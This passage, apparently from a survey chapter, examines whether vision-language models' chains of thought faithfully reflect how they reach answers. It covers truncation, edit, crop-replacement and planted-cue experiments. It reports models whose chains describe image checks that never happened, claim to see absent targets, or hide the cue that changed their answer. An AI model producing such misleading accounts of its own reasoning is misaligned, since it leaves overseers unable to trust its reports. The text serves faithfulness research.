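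### How much looking a chain needs

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Access Boundaries in Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, applied blocking to chains of thought. They let generated tokens attend to the image only up to layer $\ell$ and only for the first $\tau$ tokens of the response. The visual access boundary is the smallest such window that keeps accuracy $A$ within 5 points of its value with full access:

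$$A_{\text{full}} - A(\ell, \tau) \le 0.05$$

The main task was counting coloured shapes in computer-generated images, so that the models couldn't guess from common sense. The table gives the last layer that needed access to the image for questions about colour.

| Model (number of layers) | Direct answer | Chain, to keep its own accuracy | Chain, to match the direct answer | Average chain length (tokens) |
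|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (36) | 25 | 34 | 33 | 128 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (64) | 43 | 52 | 43 | 183 |
| InternVL3-8B (28) | 20 | 26 | never matched | 105 |
| InternVL3-14B (48) | 36 | 36 | 34 | 75 |
| InternVL3-38B (64) | 45 | 44 | 46 | 66 |

In the larger models, a chain that only had to match the accuracy of a direct answer needed access to about the same layer as the direct answer did. Osaka and colleagues concluded that chains mainly use visual information the model has already taken in, rather than repeatedly reading the image.

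The layer figures alone can't support that conclusion, because a model could read the image at every word of its chain in layers 1 to 43 and still have its boundary at layer 43. The relevant evidence comes from limiting which tokens can attend to the image. On yes-or-no questions about real photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-32B kept its accuracy when only about the first 32 tokens could attend to the image, and only up to layer 28. This is strong evidence for early reading, but it rests on 100 questions, and the chains scored slightly lower than direct answers anyway (80% versus 84%).

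A later version of the paper, retitled *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, changes the emphasis. Direct answers kept their accuracy when the image was blocked. Chains lost accuracy if the block began before the model had written out the details it needed, but lost little if it began afterwards. The vectors at the question's words were evidently not enough for the chains, and the model needed the image until it had written out the colours or shapes, which it could then count from the text.

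In the same study, Qwen2.5-VL gained most from a chain on attributes that it could list correctly for each object, such as colour in the larger versions, and almost nothing on angle and size, which it listed poorly. When the researchers gave the 3B model the correct attributes as text, with no image, chains improved counting for every attribute. In the 32B model, a simple classifier could recover angle, position and size from the internal vectors much more accurately than the model could state them. Longer reasoning doesn't fix this gap, because the missing detail never reaches the text.

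These tasks need only one pass over the image. The results may not apply to a maze or a crowded diagram, where the model must solve part of the problem before it can determine which details are relevant.

### A grounded answer and a false claim

An answer can be grounded in the image even if the model attends little to it late in its reasoning, because the model may have accurately copied the relevant details into its text earlier. Suppose a model writes "The mug is blue" while attending to the mug, reasons for 500 tokens without attending to the image again, and answers "blue". The answer is grounded because the colour came from the photo.

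The defence doesn't apply to a chain that adds, "Let me look at the photo again. Yes, the mug is blue." If the model took the colour from its earlier statement and not from the photo, the answer is still grounded, but the chain describes a check that didn't happen. A reader may think the model read the photo twice, when the second statement only repeats the first, including any mistake in it.

The swap experiment is evidence against the possibility that the model checked its reasoning against the copy of the image in the question's words instead of the image tokens. The model reread the whole sequence with the new image, so the image tokens and the question's words could carry information only about that image. Only the text of the chain still described the old one. A check against either the image tokens or the question's words should have revealed the difference, but in most cases the reasoning-trained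 models continued to follow the chain.

The experiment can't rule out that the model detected the new angle but the written one overrode it, which would fit the rise in attention after the sentence about checking. In that case, "the angle is 60°" misreports what the model detected. The experiment also doesn't show that every check is empty. Of the questions each model had answered correctly for the first image, the largest reasoning-trained model still got 228 of 675 right after the swap, and its instruction-tuned counterpart got 444 of 662. When the image stays the same and the first reading was correct, a real check and an empty one can produce identical text.

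When an image lacks the information needed to answer, it is easier to tell whether a model is really checking the image, because a real check should lead the model to admit that the image doesn't show the answer. Jin and colleagues covered the decisive part of images with a mosaic. The reasoning-trained models expressed more doubts about the image than before, but often answered anyway. In one example, OpenAI's o3, which can crop and enlarge an image while it reasons, zoomed in on the covered area, found too little detail there and declined to answer.

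## Whether the answer depends on the chain of thought

Looking at the image again helps only if what the model finds can still change its answer. The answer may in effect be fixed before the model starts writing, in which case even an accurate chain of thought has no influence on it. Researchers test for this by altering the chain and checking whether the answer changes.

### Four tests from text models

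Lanham, Chen and colleagues developed the standard tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a text-only model with 175 billion parameters. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each.

| Test | What happens to the chain | What the test looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | The researchers cut it off after each sentence and ask for the answer | Reasoning that comes after the answer is already fixed |
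| Adding mistakes | A language model rewrites one sentence wrongly, and the tested model continues from there | The same |
| Paraphrasing | A language model rewords the beginning, and the tested model continues | Information hidden in the choice of words |
| Filler | Rows of dots replace the whole chain | A benefit from extra computation alone |

In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population have at least four. When a mistake inserted into its chain of thought changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and then chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. Its answer therefore depended on the altered sentence.

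How much the answer depended on the chain of thought varied widely between tasks. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, more than 60% of answers changed when the model reasoned first instead of answering immediately, compared with fewer than 10% on three sets of school science questions. This dependence had little relation to how much reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, showed the second-highest dependence, but reasoning raised accuracy there by only one percentage point.

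Filler didn't raise accuracy, and paraphrasing barely affected it. The benefit of reasoning in this model came neither from extra computation alone nor from hidden signals in the wording.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues' explanation is that a more capable model can often answer without the chain. Low dependence on the chain may therefore just mean that the question was easy for the model. The researchers also point out that reasoning written after the answer is already determined can still be faithful.

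### Truncation with an image in view

When researchers edit a VLM's chain of thought, they leave the image in the input. In the earlier parking example, the ticket shows 11:40, the clock shows 13:50 and the limit is two hours. If the chain is edited to say that the car arrived at 12:40, the answer to "Has it overstayed?" should change from yes to no. If the answer stays "yes", the model may have computed it before writing the chain, or it may have detected the conflict and reread the ticket. The test scores both cases the same, although the chain would be irrelevant in the first and the second would be good reasoning.

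Sánchez Villegas and colleagues ran the truncation test on 18 VLMs, 12 instruction-tuned and six reasoning-trained. Each model wrote a chain of up to five steps for multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and science. The researchers then kept only the first $t$ steps, added "Answer:" and recorded the probability of each option letter. Using letters avoids counting new wording as a new answer, an error that had produced scores of 0% and 100% in earlier edit tests. Accuracy after $t$ steps is the share of problems on which the correct option has the highest probability.

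The probabilities for answers that ended up right and wrong separated early. Later steps mostly strengthened whichever option was already ahead. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, the reasoning-trained models became steadily more accurate with more of the chain, but the instruction-tuned models' accuracy changed little. On ScienceQA, accuracy started high and stayed high in most models.

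The study also recorded when each model committed to an answer, meaning the earliest step after which its top answer no longer changed. In runs without a step limit, the median was step 0 on problems that the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B got right, so it had usually committed before writing anything. Its reasoning-trained counterpart typically committed later when it was right (median step 6) than when it was wrong (median step 1).

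In one example, the reasoning-trained 32B model switched to a wrong answer before it stated a reason for it. Two straight lines cross, angle 1 is 50°, and angle 2 is opposite it, so angle 2 is also 50°. The model's top answer was 50° before any reasoning. It switched to 130° after a first step that only restated the problem, and the false claim that the two angles are adjacent didn't appear until the third step. A near tie between the options could also produce such a switch, so this case alone is weak evidence that the model commits to an answer before stating its reason.

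### Net gain

Truncation curves don't separate answers that the chain corrected from answers that it spoiled. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues therefore compute a net gain. Let $b=1$ if the model is right before the chain and $f=1$ if it is right afterwards, with 0 for wrong. Then

$$\text{net gain} = \frac{\#(b=0,\ f=1)}{\#(b=0)} - \frac{\#(b=1,\ f=0)}{\#(b=1)}$$

where # counts problems. Suppose a model initially gets 60 of 100 problems right. If reasoning corrects 20 of the 40 wrong answers and spoils 6 of the 60 right ones, the net gain is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Accuracy rises by only 14 points, from 60% to 74%.

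MathVerse presents each problem in five versions that move information from the text to the diagram. The text-dominant version describes everything in words, while the vision-only version puts even the question in the image. Here are the counts for the two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, with the net gains they imply:

| Model and problem version | Right before the chain | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
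|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, text-dominant | 272 of 436 | 96 of 164 | 30 of 272 | 0.48 |
| Instruction-tuned, vision-only | 153 of 436 | 146 of 283 | 47 of 153 | 0.21 |
| Reasoning-trained, text-dominant | 127 of 436 | 185 of 309 | 5 of 127 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning-trained, vision-only | 108 of 436 | 162 of 328 | 16 of 108 | 0.35 |

The paper concludes that reasoning training makes chains of thought better at correcting errors, and that in Qwen3-VL this advantage shrinks as problems become more visual. The reasoning-trained InternVL3.5 models had modest gains throughout, slightly larger on the more visual problems. For instruction-tuned models, the paper describes gains that grow towards vision-only problems, but the counts above fall from 0.48 to 0.21, so that part of the contrast is uncertain.

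The reasoning-trained model's low starting scores also weaken the comparison between the two kinds of training. When it had to answer at once, it got 127 and 108 out of 436 right, close to the roughly 109 expected from guessing among four options. Most of its "corrections" were therefore probably first attempts at solving the problem. On text-dominant problems, the instruction-tuned model had the lower net gain but finished with more right answers, 338 against 307.

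### False captions and wrong openings

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, added false text instead of cutting the chain short. They tested five models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, mainly on counting and spatial relations. The first test puts a false caption in the prompt. If the question is how many chairs are in the image, the caption might give the wrong number. The second test puts the same false claim at the start of the model's chain, and the model continues from there. The third replaces the reasoning with a stock phrase announcing the final answer.

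The models often answered correctly without a chain of thought, but a bad chain could still make them answer wrongly. Removing the reasoning changed accuracy by less than 2.5 points on four of the five main benchmarks, and on the fifth, two models improved by 5 and 6 points. False captions and wrong openings to the chain lowered accuracy substantially. After a wrong opening, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 gave the correct option a probability close to zero. Adding "But I think" to the end of the opening recovered much of the loss.

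Some models kept the right answer despite the wrong opening, but sometimes that answer didn't match the chain's conclusion. Zhao and colleagues had a language model check each response for this match, which they call faithfulness, though they acknowledge that it is weaker than faithfulness to the model's internal process. In one response, the chain argued that the room had one curtain, but the model chose the option for two, which was correct. The models that best withstood wrong openings also had the most such mismatches. Their answers were reliable partly because they didn't follow from the chain, so the chain would have misled anyone reading it.

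The clearest case is SpaceR, where the probability the model gave the right option under the normal prompt predicted very well whether it would still be right after a wrong opening (AUROC 0.945). For VLAA-Thinker, the AUROC was 0.611. According to *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, most correct answers after a false caption came from chains that described the image and never mentioned the caption.

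Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. As reinforcement learning progressed, accuracy rose but consistency between the chain of thought and the answer generally declined. Rewarding consistency preserved it. But when they combined this reward with training examples that contained both true and false added text, the model learned to rely on the true text instead of telling the two apart. Variation between random seeds sometimes exceeded the effect of the training data.

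Four closed models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy than the open models and had more consistent chains. The researchers couldn't write the opening directly into these models' chains, so they put it in the prompt and told the models to start from it. An opening in the prompt may be easier to disregard than one already in the chain, so the comparison with open models is less direct.

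### When the model overlooks its own chain

A more drastic edit replaces the whole chain with one about a different image. Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa, in *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought* (CVPR 2026), tried this on the GQA questions about objects and relations. The model first wrote a chain and then answered in a separate step, with or without the image. These are the accuracies of two Gemma 3 models:

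| Input when answering | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Image and the model's own chain | 41.1% | 41.8% |
| Image and an unrelated chain | 41.9% | 41.8% |
| Own chain, no image | 40.2% | 37.9% |
| Unrelated chain, no image | 7.4% | 16.2% |

The chain's content made a large difference when the models did not have the image, but when they did, an unrelated chain worked as well as the right one. This suggests that the models mostly did not use the chain's content when they had the image. Individual answers could have changed in opposite directions and left the averages equal, but it would be a coincidence for these changes to cancel so closely in both models.

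This seems to conflict with the image-swap experiment in the previous section, where reasoning-trained models followed the chain even when the image contradicted it. The tasks may explain the difference. GQA questions can often be answered by looking briefly at the photo, and a chain about another photo is easy to recognise as irrelevant. In the swap experiment, the chain was a long calculation that matched the new image in all but one detail, and it already contained an answer.

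Yamaguchi and colleagues' remedy, rationale-enhanced decoding (RED), runs the model twice for each word of the answer. One run sees the image $x$ and the question $q$, and the other sees the chain $r$ and the question. RED then multiplies the two probabilities:

$$\hat p(y_i) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, q)\; p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, r, q)^{\lambda}$$

$Z$ rescales the results so they add up to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the chain. In practice, the method adds the log-probabilities, multiplying those from the chain by $\lambda$. A word scores well only if both the image and the chain make it reasonably likely.

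Suppose the run with the image gives "blue" 0.5, "green" 0.4 and "white" 0.1, while the run with the chain gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the products are 0.10, 0.28 and 0.01, so "green" is the most likely answer, at about 72% after normalizing. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the chain has little weight, and "blue" remains the most likely at 48%, compared with 43% for "green".

The formula is also the exact solution to an optimisation problem. Among all distributions $\pi$ for the next word, it maximises

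$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, r, q)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, q)\right), \qquad \lambda = 1/\beta$$

The first term rewards words that the chain supports, and the second penalises departures from the model's predictions given the image. The proof shows that RED is the best trade-off between them, but not that this trade-off gives the most accurate answers. Both runs also include the question in their input, so a word that the question alone makes likely is favoured twice.

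With RED, the answer does depend on the content of the chain. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on GQA, where the model scored 60.9% without a chain. The chains were structured lists of objects and their relations.

| Source of the chain | Ordinary use of the chain | RED |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46.7% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4 | 50.9% | 63.1% |
| An unrelated image | 51.8% | 41.7% |

Most of RED's 15-point improvement on the model's own chains comes from undoing the harm the chains had caused, since the result is only one point above the score without a chain. RED's formula also makes the answer depend on the chain by design. The improvement shows that the chains contain usable information, but not that they describe how the model would otherwise have reached its answer. Neither run receives both the image and the chain, so neither can compare them.

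### The reasoning or the answer inside it

When changing the chain changes the answer, the reasoning may not be responsible, because a chain usually contains the answer too. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the reasoning from that of the stated answer, using 50 scenes made by recolouring objects in COCO photographs. Each input contained cues that pointed Qwen2.5-VL-7B to a wrong option. The researchers kept this input fixed, placed different texts at the start of the model's response and scored the answer options that followed.

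With the chain that the model had written under the influence of the cues, it got 3 of the 50 right. With the chain it had written for the same scene without cues (the clean chain), it got 30 right. This looks like strong evidence that good reasoning rescued the answer, until one compares the other three conditions:

| | Clean answer included | Clean answer left out |
|---|---|---|
| With the clean reasoning | 30 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
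| Without the reasoning | 38 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Supplying the answer raised the score from 0 to 38 without the reasoning and from 1 to 30 with it. Supplying the reasoning raised the score by one without the answer and lowered it by eight with it. The suggested answer was always the one the model had given without cues, and the model followed it in all 50 scenes, including the 12 where it was wrong.

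The experiment doesn't show that visual reasoning is useless. With the answer removed, the clean chains were mostly generic strategy, with some unverified claims about the image. A detailed description of the relevant object might have worked better, but for a question about the object's colour, it would almost give the answer away. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also didn't test chains from other scenes or filler of the same length, and they ran the full set of conditions on only one model and one task.

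The same ambiguity affects the earlier tests. Lanham and colleagues note that the answer almost always appeared in the last steps of their model's chain, so cutting off those steps removes the answer along with the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues used wrong openings that explicitly include the wrong answer.

A more informative edit would change an intermediate fact with an exactly predictable effect on the answer. In the algebra example, changing 24% to 20% led to 6%, which did not appear in the edit. For the parked car, one could ask how many minutes it has overstayed and change the arrival time in the chain from 11:40 to 11:30. If the answer changed from 10 minutes to 20, the model must have calculated with the altered time, because neither the image nor the edit contains that answer.

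### Chains the model would not have written

Balasubramanian and colleagues object that the model would not have written the edited chains itself, and this objection applies to most of these experiments. Such text can bias a test in either direction. It may confuse the model and change an answer that never depended on the original chain, or the model may ignore it and keep an answer that did depend on the original.

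Some tests are more exposed to this problem than others. Filler is the most artificial, and it slightly lowered accuracy on some of Lanham and colleagues' tasks, possibly because the model had seen nothing like it in training. Their mistake test changes only one sentence and lets the model write the rest. Truncation keeps the model's own words but forces it to answer at a point where it would have continued. This is especially unnatural for a reasoning-trained model and may be why Qwen3-VL-8B started so close to chance.

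Zhao and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that unfamiliar input isn't the main cause of their results. First, the uninformative caption "This is an image." left accuracy almost unchanged, while correct captions and correct openings to the chain raised it. The effect therefore depended on what the added text said, at least for captions, since there was no equally neutral opening. Second, models that had seen altered examples in training came close to their normal accuracy with false captions but improved less with wrong openings, even though those openings were now familiar.

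Researchers could avoid the objection by comparing only chains that the model wrote itself, for example by sampling many responses to the same image and question. But then they would not be intervening on the chain, so a hidden common cause could explain any correlation between the chain and the answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes another approach from research on text models, which makes the model unlearn a reasoning step instead of editing the text, then checks whether its prediction changes. This avoids the artificial chain, but, like retraining a classifier on partly erased images, it tests a different model from the one whose explanation was in question.

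## Chains of thought that box or crop the image

Some VLMs put a location, or a piece of the image, into the chain of thought, because a written step such as "the ticket shows 11:40" doesn't indicate where in the photo the time came from. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes cropping and zooming as ways to examine details that a model might miss in a single view of the whole image.

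In crop-and-return reasoning, the model writes the coordinates of a box, for example around the ticket on a car's dashboard. A program cuts that box out of the original image and enlarges it. The vision encoder turns the crop into new image tokens, which join the sequence after the model's text. The model then continues writing and can either crop again or answer. If $T_i$ is the text of a step and $V_i$ is the crop that comes back, the response is

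$$(T_0, V_0),\ (T_1, V_1),\ \ldots,\ (T_k, V_k),\ A$$

where $A$ is the answer. The crop helps with small print because a ticket that took up one or two patches in the full image now takes up many.

Crops look like a remedy for unfaithful chains because each step points to something a reader can check. But a step can fail in three ways:

- The box is on the wrong object, such as the ticket in the next car.
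- The text misreports the crop, for example by giving 11:20 for a ticket that shows 11:40.
- The answer doesn't depend on the crop.

A reader can spot a wrong box or a misread ticket by looking at the crop, but finding out whether the model's answer depended on the crop requires an intervention.

### Replacing the crop or the text

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu and colleagues tested DeepEyes and PixelReasoner, two models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning to crop images. They used V\* and HR-Bench, which ask about small details in large photographs. To alter the visual part of a chain, they replaced the crop with one from a randomly moved and resized box that barely overlapped the original. To alter the text, they had GPT-4o insert one mistake. They altered only one part at a time, then had the model answer.

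On V\*, the wrong crop lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point for DeepEyes and 1.6 points for PixelReasoner, while the wrong text lowered it by 13.1 and 8.2 points. On the largest HR-Bench images, the wrong crop changed accuracy by less than a point for either model. None of the average changes from wrong crops was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models make little use of the visual evidence in their chains and reason mainly from the text.

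However, the comparison between text and crops is uneven. GPT-4o was instructed to replace the correct value with one of the wrong answer options, so the altered text supported a particular wrong answer, whereas the replacement crop usually lacked the evidence. A closer match would be a crop of a ticket showing a different time, similar to the image swaps described earlier.

The original image also stayed in the input throughout. With a wrong option planted in the text, DeepEyes still answered about 76% of the V\* questions correctly, compared with 89% normally, so most of its correct answers needed neither the crop nor accurate text. The experiment is good evidence that these two models made little use of their crops, but not that they ignored the image.

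### Whether the crop contains the evidence

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the crops themselves. A crop is relevant if it supports everything in the model's answer. It is sufficient if GPT-4o can answer the question correctly from the crops and their positions alone. On V\*, 50% of DeepEyes's chains had relevant crops and 59% had sufficient ones. For PixelReasoner, the figures were 26% and 41%. GPT-4o's judgments matched human annotations about 90% of the time on this benchmark.

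DeepEyes's crops were relevant for 76% of questions about a single object's attributes but only 10% of questions about spatial relations. The crops covered less than 1% of the image on average, which is rarely enough to show two objects. A crop that shows only one of the objects is insufficient by itself but can still be useful, because the model also has the full image and can find the other object there.

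The sufficiency test, like AnswerMap's strips, shows what can be recognised in part of an image, but not where the original answer came from. DeepEyes's crops were sufficient for more than half of the V\* questions, yet replacing the crops hardly affected its accuracy.

### Rewarding the content of the crop

Liu and colleagues blame the training rewards, which encourage models to include crops regardless of what the crops show. To test this, they trained the same starting model with different rewards. With PixelReasoner's reward, which encourages cropping, only 8% of chains on V\* had sufficient crops, compared with 29% when they rewarded only accuracy and correct format. Rewarding cropping thus made the crops worse, but most chains lacked sufficient crops even without that reward.

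Their own reward adds a term for the crops' content:

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r_s\, r_m, \qquad r_m = \frac{\bar n}{n}$$

The sufficiency term $r_s$ is 1 if a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answers correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. Here $n$ is the number of image tokens in the crops, and $\bar n$ is its average over the trained model's responses to the same question. If the average is 400 tokens, a sufficient crop of 200 tokens gets a bonus of 1, while one of 800 gets 0.25. Without $r_m$, the trained model learned to select the entire image as its crop, usually twice.

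These are the results on V\*:

| Model | Relevant crops | Sufficient crops | Accuracy change, wrong crop | Accuracy change, wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 50.0% | 59.4% | −1.0 | −13.1 |
| PixelReasoner | 26.2% | 41.0% | −1.6 | −8.2 |
| Trained with the new reward | 61.3% | 75.9% | −3.7 | −17.8 |

The new reward clearly improved the crops, though the sufficiency score measures almost exactly what the training rewarded. The evidence that the model used its crops more is much weaker. V\* has 191 questions, so a drop of 3.7 points is a net loss of seven correct answers. The effect was significant on V\* as a whole but not on either version of HR-Bench as a whole. It was also not significant when the researchers replaced the V\* crops with random noise or masked the evidence inside them. The model also became more dependent on the text.

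### Models that do use their crops

Later tests show that Liu and colleagues' finding doesn't hold for every cropping model. Wang and colleagues replaced every returned crop with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the image while the model was still reasoning, so that it could react. These are the results on V\*:

| Model | Accuracy, real crops | Accuracy, random crops | Runs that reached the limit on crops |
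|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| PixelReasoner | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

The last three models often wrote that the crop didn't match their request and tried again until they ran out of attempts, so some of the drop came from runs that ended without an answer. When the researchers forced an answer at the limit, accuracy was still well below normal.

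To measure the effect of a single crop, Wang and colleagues computed the gap $g$ between the probability of the correct option and that of the strongest wrong one. The "visual evidence gain" of a crop is

$$\mathrm{VEG} = g_{\text{real crop}} - g_{\text{random crop}}$$

with everything before the crop held fixed. In DeepEyes, the gap grew by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one. Most of the model's added confidence came with the act of cropping, whatever the crop showed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap grew by 0.20 after a real crop and by almost nothing after a random one.

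Even so, 56% of Qwen3-VL-8B's crops had almost no effect. In 64% of cases, the model already favoured the correct option by more than 0.95 before it cropped, so there was little to gain. In the remaining cases, the average gain was 0.55. When a crop changes nothing, the model may therefore be checking an answer it has already settled on, rather than failing to read the crop.

Higher accuracy after training is also poor evidence that a model uses its crops. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained two Qwen models to crop and tested them with and without the tool throughout training. By their measure, over 70% of the change in performance also appeared without the tool. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) kept the text of the crop requests in training but removed the returned pixels, and average performance across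 its benchmarks was no worse. Much of the benefit may come from having the model state what it needs to find.

Crops sometimes supply the missing evidence. Ma and colleagues collected 187 questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered incorrectly without the cropping tool but correctly with it. In 174 of them (93%), human reviewers and Gemini 3 Pro both judged that the model had used the crop as a person would. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figure was 52 of 82 (63%).

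### Whether the text matches the crop

A model can box the right object and still misread it. Ma and colleagues examined 99 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong both with and without cropping. The crop was wrong in 52 cases. In 37, it showed enough for a person to answer, and in the other 10, it showed the right place but the target was still hard to make out.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested directly whether a model's text matches the crop it receives. They replaced each model's first crop on V\* with either a crop centred on the target or a random crop without it. A judge then recorded whether the model's next step described the target as visible.

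| Model | Said a visible target was absent | Said an absent target was visible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% |

DeepEyes wrote that it saw the target almost regardless of what the crop showed. For 88% of questions, it wrote an answer before requesting the crop, and in 95% of those cases its final answer was the same. In one case, it wrote that a cart was green before zooming in. The colour may well have come from the full image, so the answer could be grounded even though the chain presented the crop as its source.

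Rewarding good crops does not ensure that a model correctly reports what is visible. *CodeV* (2025) describes training that rewards relevant crops and penalises large, uninformative ones. The resulting model rarely claimed to see a target that was absent, but it usually said that a target in plain view was missing. Liu and colleagues' reward also evaluates the crop and not what the model writes about it, so it could allow the same failure.

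Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to training questions that a model can answer without zooming, since nothing then forces it to read the crop. This would also explain why Liu and colleagues got poor crops when they rewarded only accuracy and format. For their own model, FaithTwI, Zhao and colleagues kept only questions on which a correct crop $V^+$ raised the current model's accuracy by at least $\delta$:

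$$\mathrm{acc}(I, V^+, q) - \mathrm{acc}(I, q) \ge \delta$$

FaithTwI's training rewarded correct answers without a crop when the model didn't need one. The model correctly reported whether the target was visible in 94.5% of cases. On the largest HR-Bench images, it scored 77.3% with cropping and 71.5% without.

But most of its improvement in reading crops seems to come from 1,000 worked examples it was trained on before reinforcement learning. In these examples, the text describes each crop and states whether the target is in it. When trained without them, the model was right about the target only 51.9% of the time, compared with 91.9% when trained without the question selection and the extra reward.

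### Boxes attached to written steps

Some chains name boxes without returning any pixels. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VG-CoT*, built 13,826 examples of such chains automatically:

1. An object detector and a text reader find objects and printed words in the image and record their positions.
2. GPT-4o receives the image, the question, the correct answer and these positions, and writes step-by-step reasoning that refers to them.
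3. A second detector searches the image for the objects that the reasoning mentions and links their boxes to the steps.

GPT-4o had the answer before it wrote the reasoning, and the last stage added boxes after the text was finished. The examples therefore train a model to justify an answer with locations rather than use them to find it.

Training on the dataset raised the accuracy of all four models in the study. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, went from 68.5% to 73.6%. GPT-4o also rated the models' reasoning higher after training, but its ratings may be biased towards the style of the training examples, which it generated.

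Lim and colleagues' "faithful score" is the share of correct answers among responses whose reasoning GPT-4o rated at least 4 out of 5. A model that guessed correctly and then wrote a convincing justification would still score well. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, training raised the rating for reasoning from 76.2 to 87.3 but lowered the faithful score from 69.7 to 66.2, so highly rated reasoning was slightly less likely to come with a correct answer.

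The evaluation provides more evidence about whether the boxes are in the right place. At the usual threshold of 50% overlap, the two LLaVA models had average precisions of 44.5 and 48.7 out of 100, and they did worst on printed text. But the reference boxes came from the automatic pipeline, so a model that copied a detector's mistake would get credit for it. Lim and colleagues didn't test whether changing a box changes the answer.

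### A trained visual grounder

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* replaces the crop with vectors. The model writes a sub-question that requires looking at the image, and a small network called a visual grounder uses the sub-question to gather information from the image features. The grounder returns 32 vectors, which take the place of a crop's tokens in the sequence. The model then writes what it has found and continues. These vectors can represent things that no single box contains, such as the dominant colour of a room.

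The masking test described earlier gave the most favourable result for this kind of chain. Hiding the regions that the grounder attended to lowered accuracy on V\* by 47 points, compared with 6 for random regions. The grounder evidently found the parts of the image that the questions depended on.

The test doesn't establish that the answer depended on the grounder's vectors. The language model also receives the image directly, so a mask over the image would hide the object from both the grounder and the language model. The original model, without a grounder, scored 79.6% on V\*, so adding the grounder and its training gained about 4 points, far less than the 47 points lost to masking. Masking the small target objects would probably cause a similar drop whichever method located them.

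A more direct test would leave the image intact and replace the grounder's vectors with those from another photo, much as Liu and colleagues replaced crops. Checking the vectors themselves would be harder for a reader. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* acknowledges that they are less readable than crops and offers the written sub-questions and attention maps as a partial substitute.

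## Whether the chain of thought admits what changed the answer

A crop or a box shows the reader evidence in the image, but it does not explain an answer that came from something else, such as an opinion in the prompt. To test whether a chain of thought mentions such influences, researchers add a cue that biases the model towards a particular answer and then read the chain. Because they added the cue, they know one real cause of the answer.

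### The planted-cue test

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to text-only models. In one version, the prompt contains several solved multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer is always the first option. In another, the user suggests an answer. GPT-3.5-generation models followed these cues, and their chains of thought gave reasons for the new answer without mentioning the cue.

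Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, carry out the test in two steps:

1. Ask each question with and without the cue, and keep only the questions on which the model switches to the cued answer.
2. Have another language model judge whether the chain describes the cue's influence. Repeating the cue's words is not enough.

The result is a rate:

$$\text{acknowledgment rate} = \frac{\#(\text{switched and acknowledged})}{\#(\text{switched})}$$

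One test question asks which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. A model answered correctly ("Mississippian") until the prompt claimed that a Stanford professor favoured "Hohokam". In one response, the model noted that Mississippian seemed to fit best but deferred to the professor, which counts as acknowledgment. In another, it simply asserted that the Hohokam culture was associated with the temple-mound builders.

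When it switched its answer, the reasoning-trained DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the related DeepSeek-V3. Models acknowledged less direct cues less often. When a black square marked the suggested option, three reasoning-trained models acknowledged it 17 to 35% of the time. When the user only objected and asked "Are you sure?", all models acknowledged the influence at or near 0% of the time.

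Chua and Evans suggest that the difference comes from how developers reward the models. Reinforcement learning for reasoning mostly rewards correct answers, whatever the chain contains. Training for other models rewards the whole response, and a rater may prefer a confident but false argument to an admission that the model followed the cue. GPT-4o, used in place of such a rater, preferred the responses that didn't mention the cue.

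### Cues in the picture

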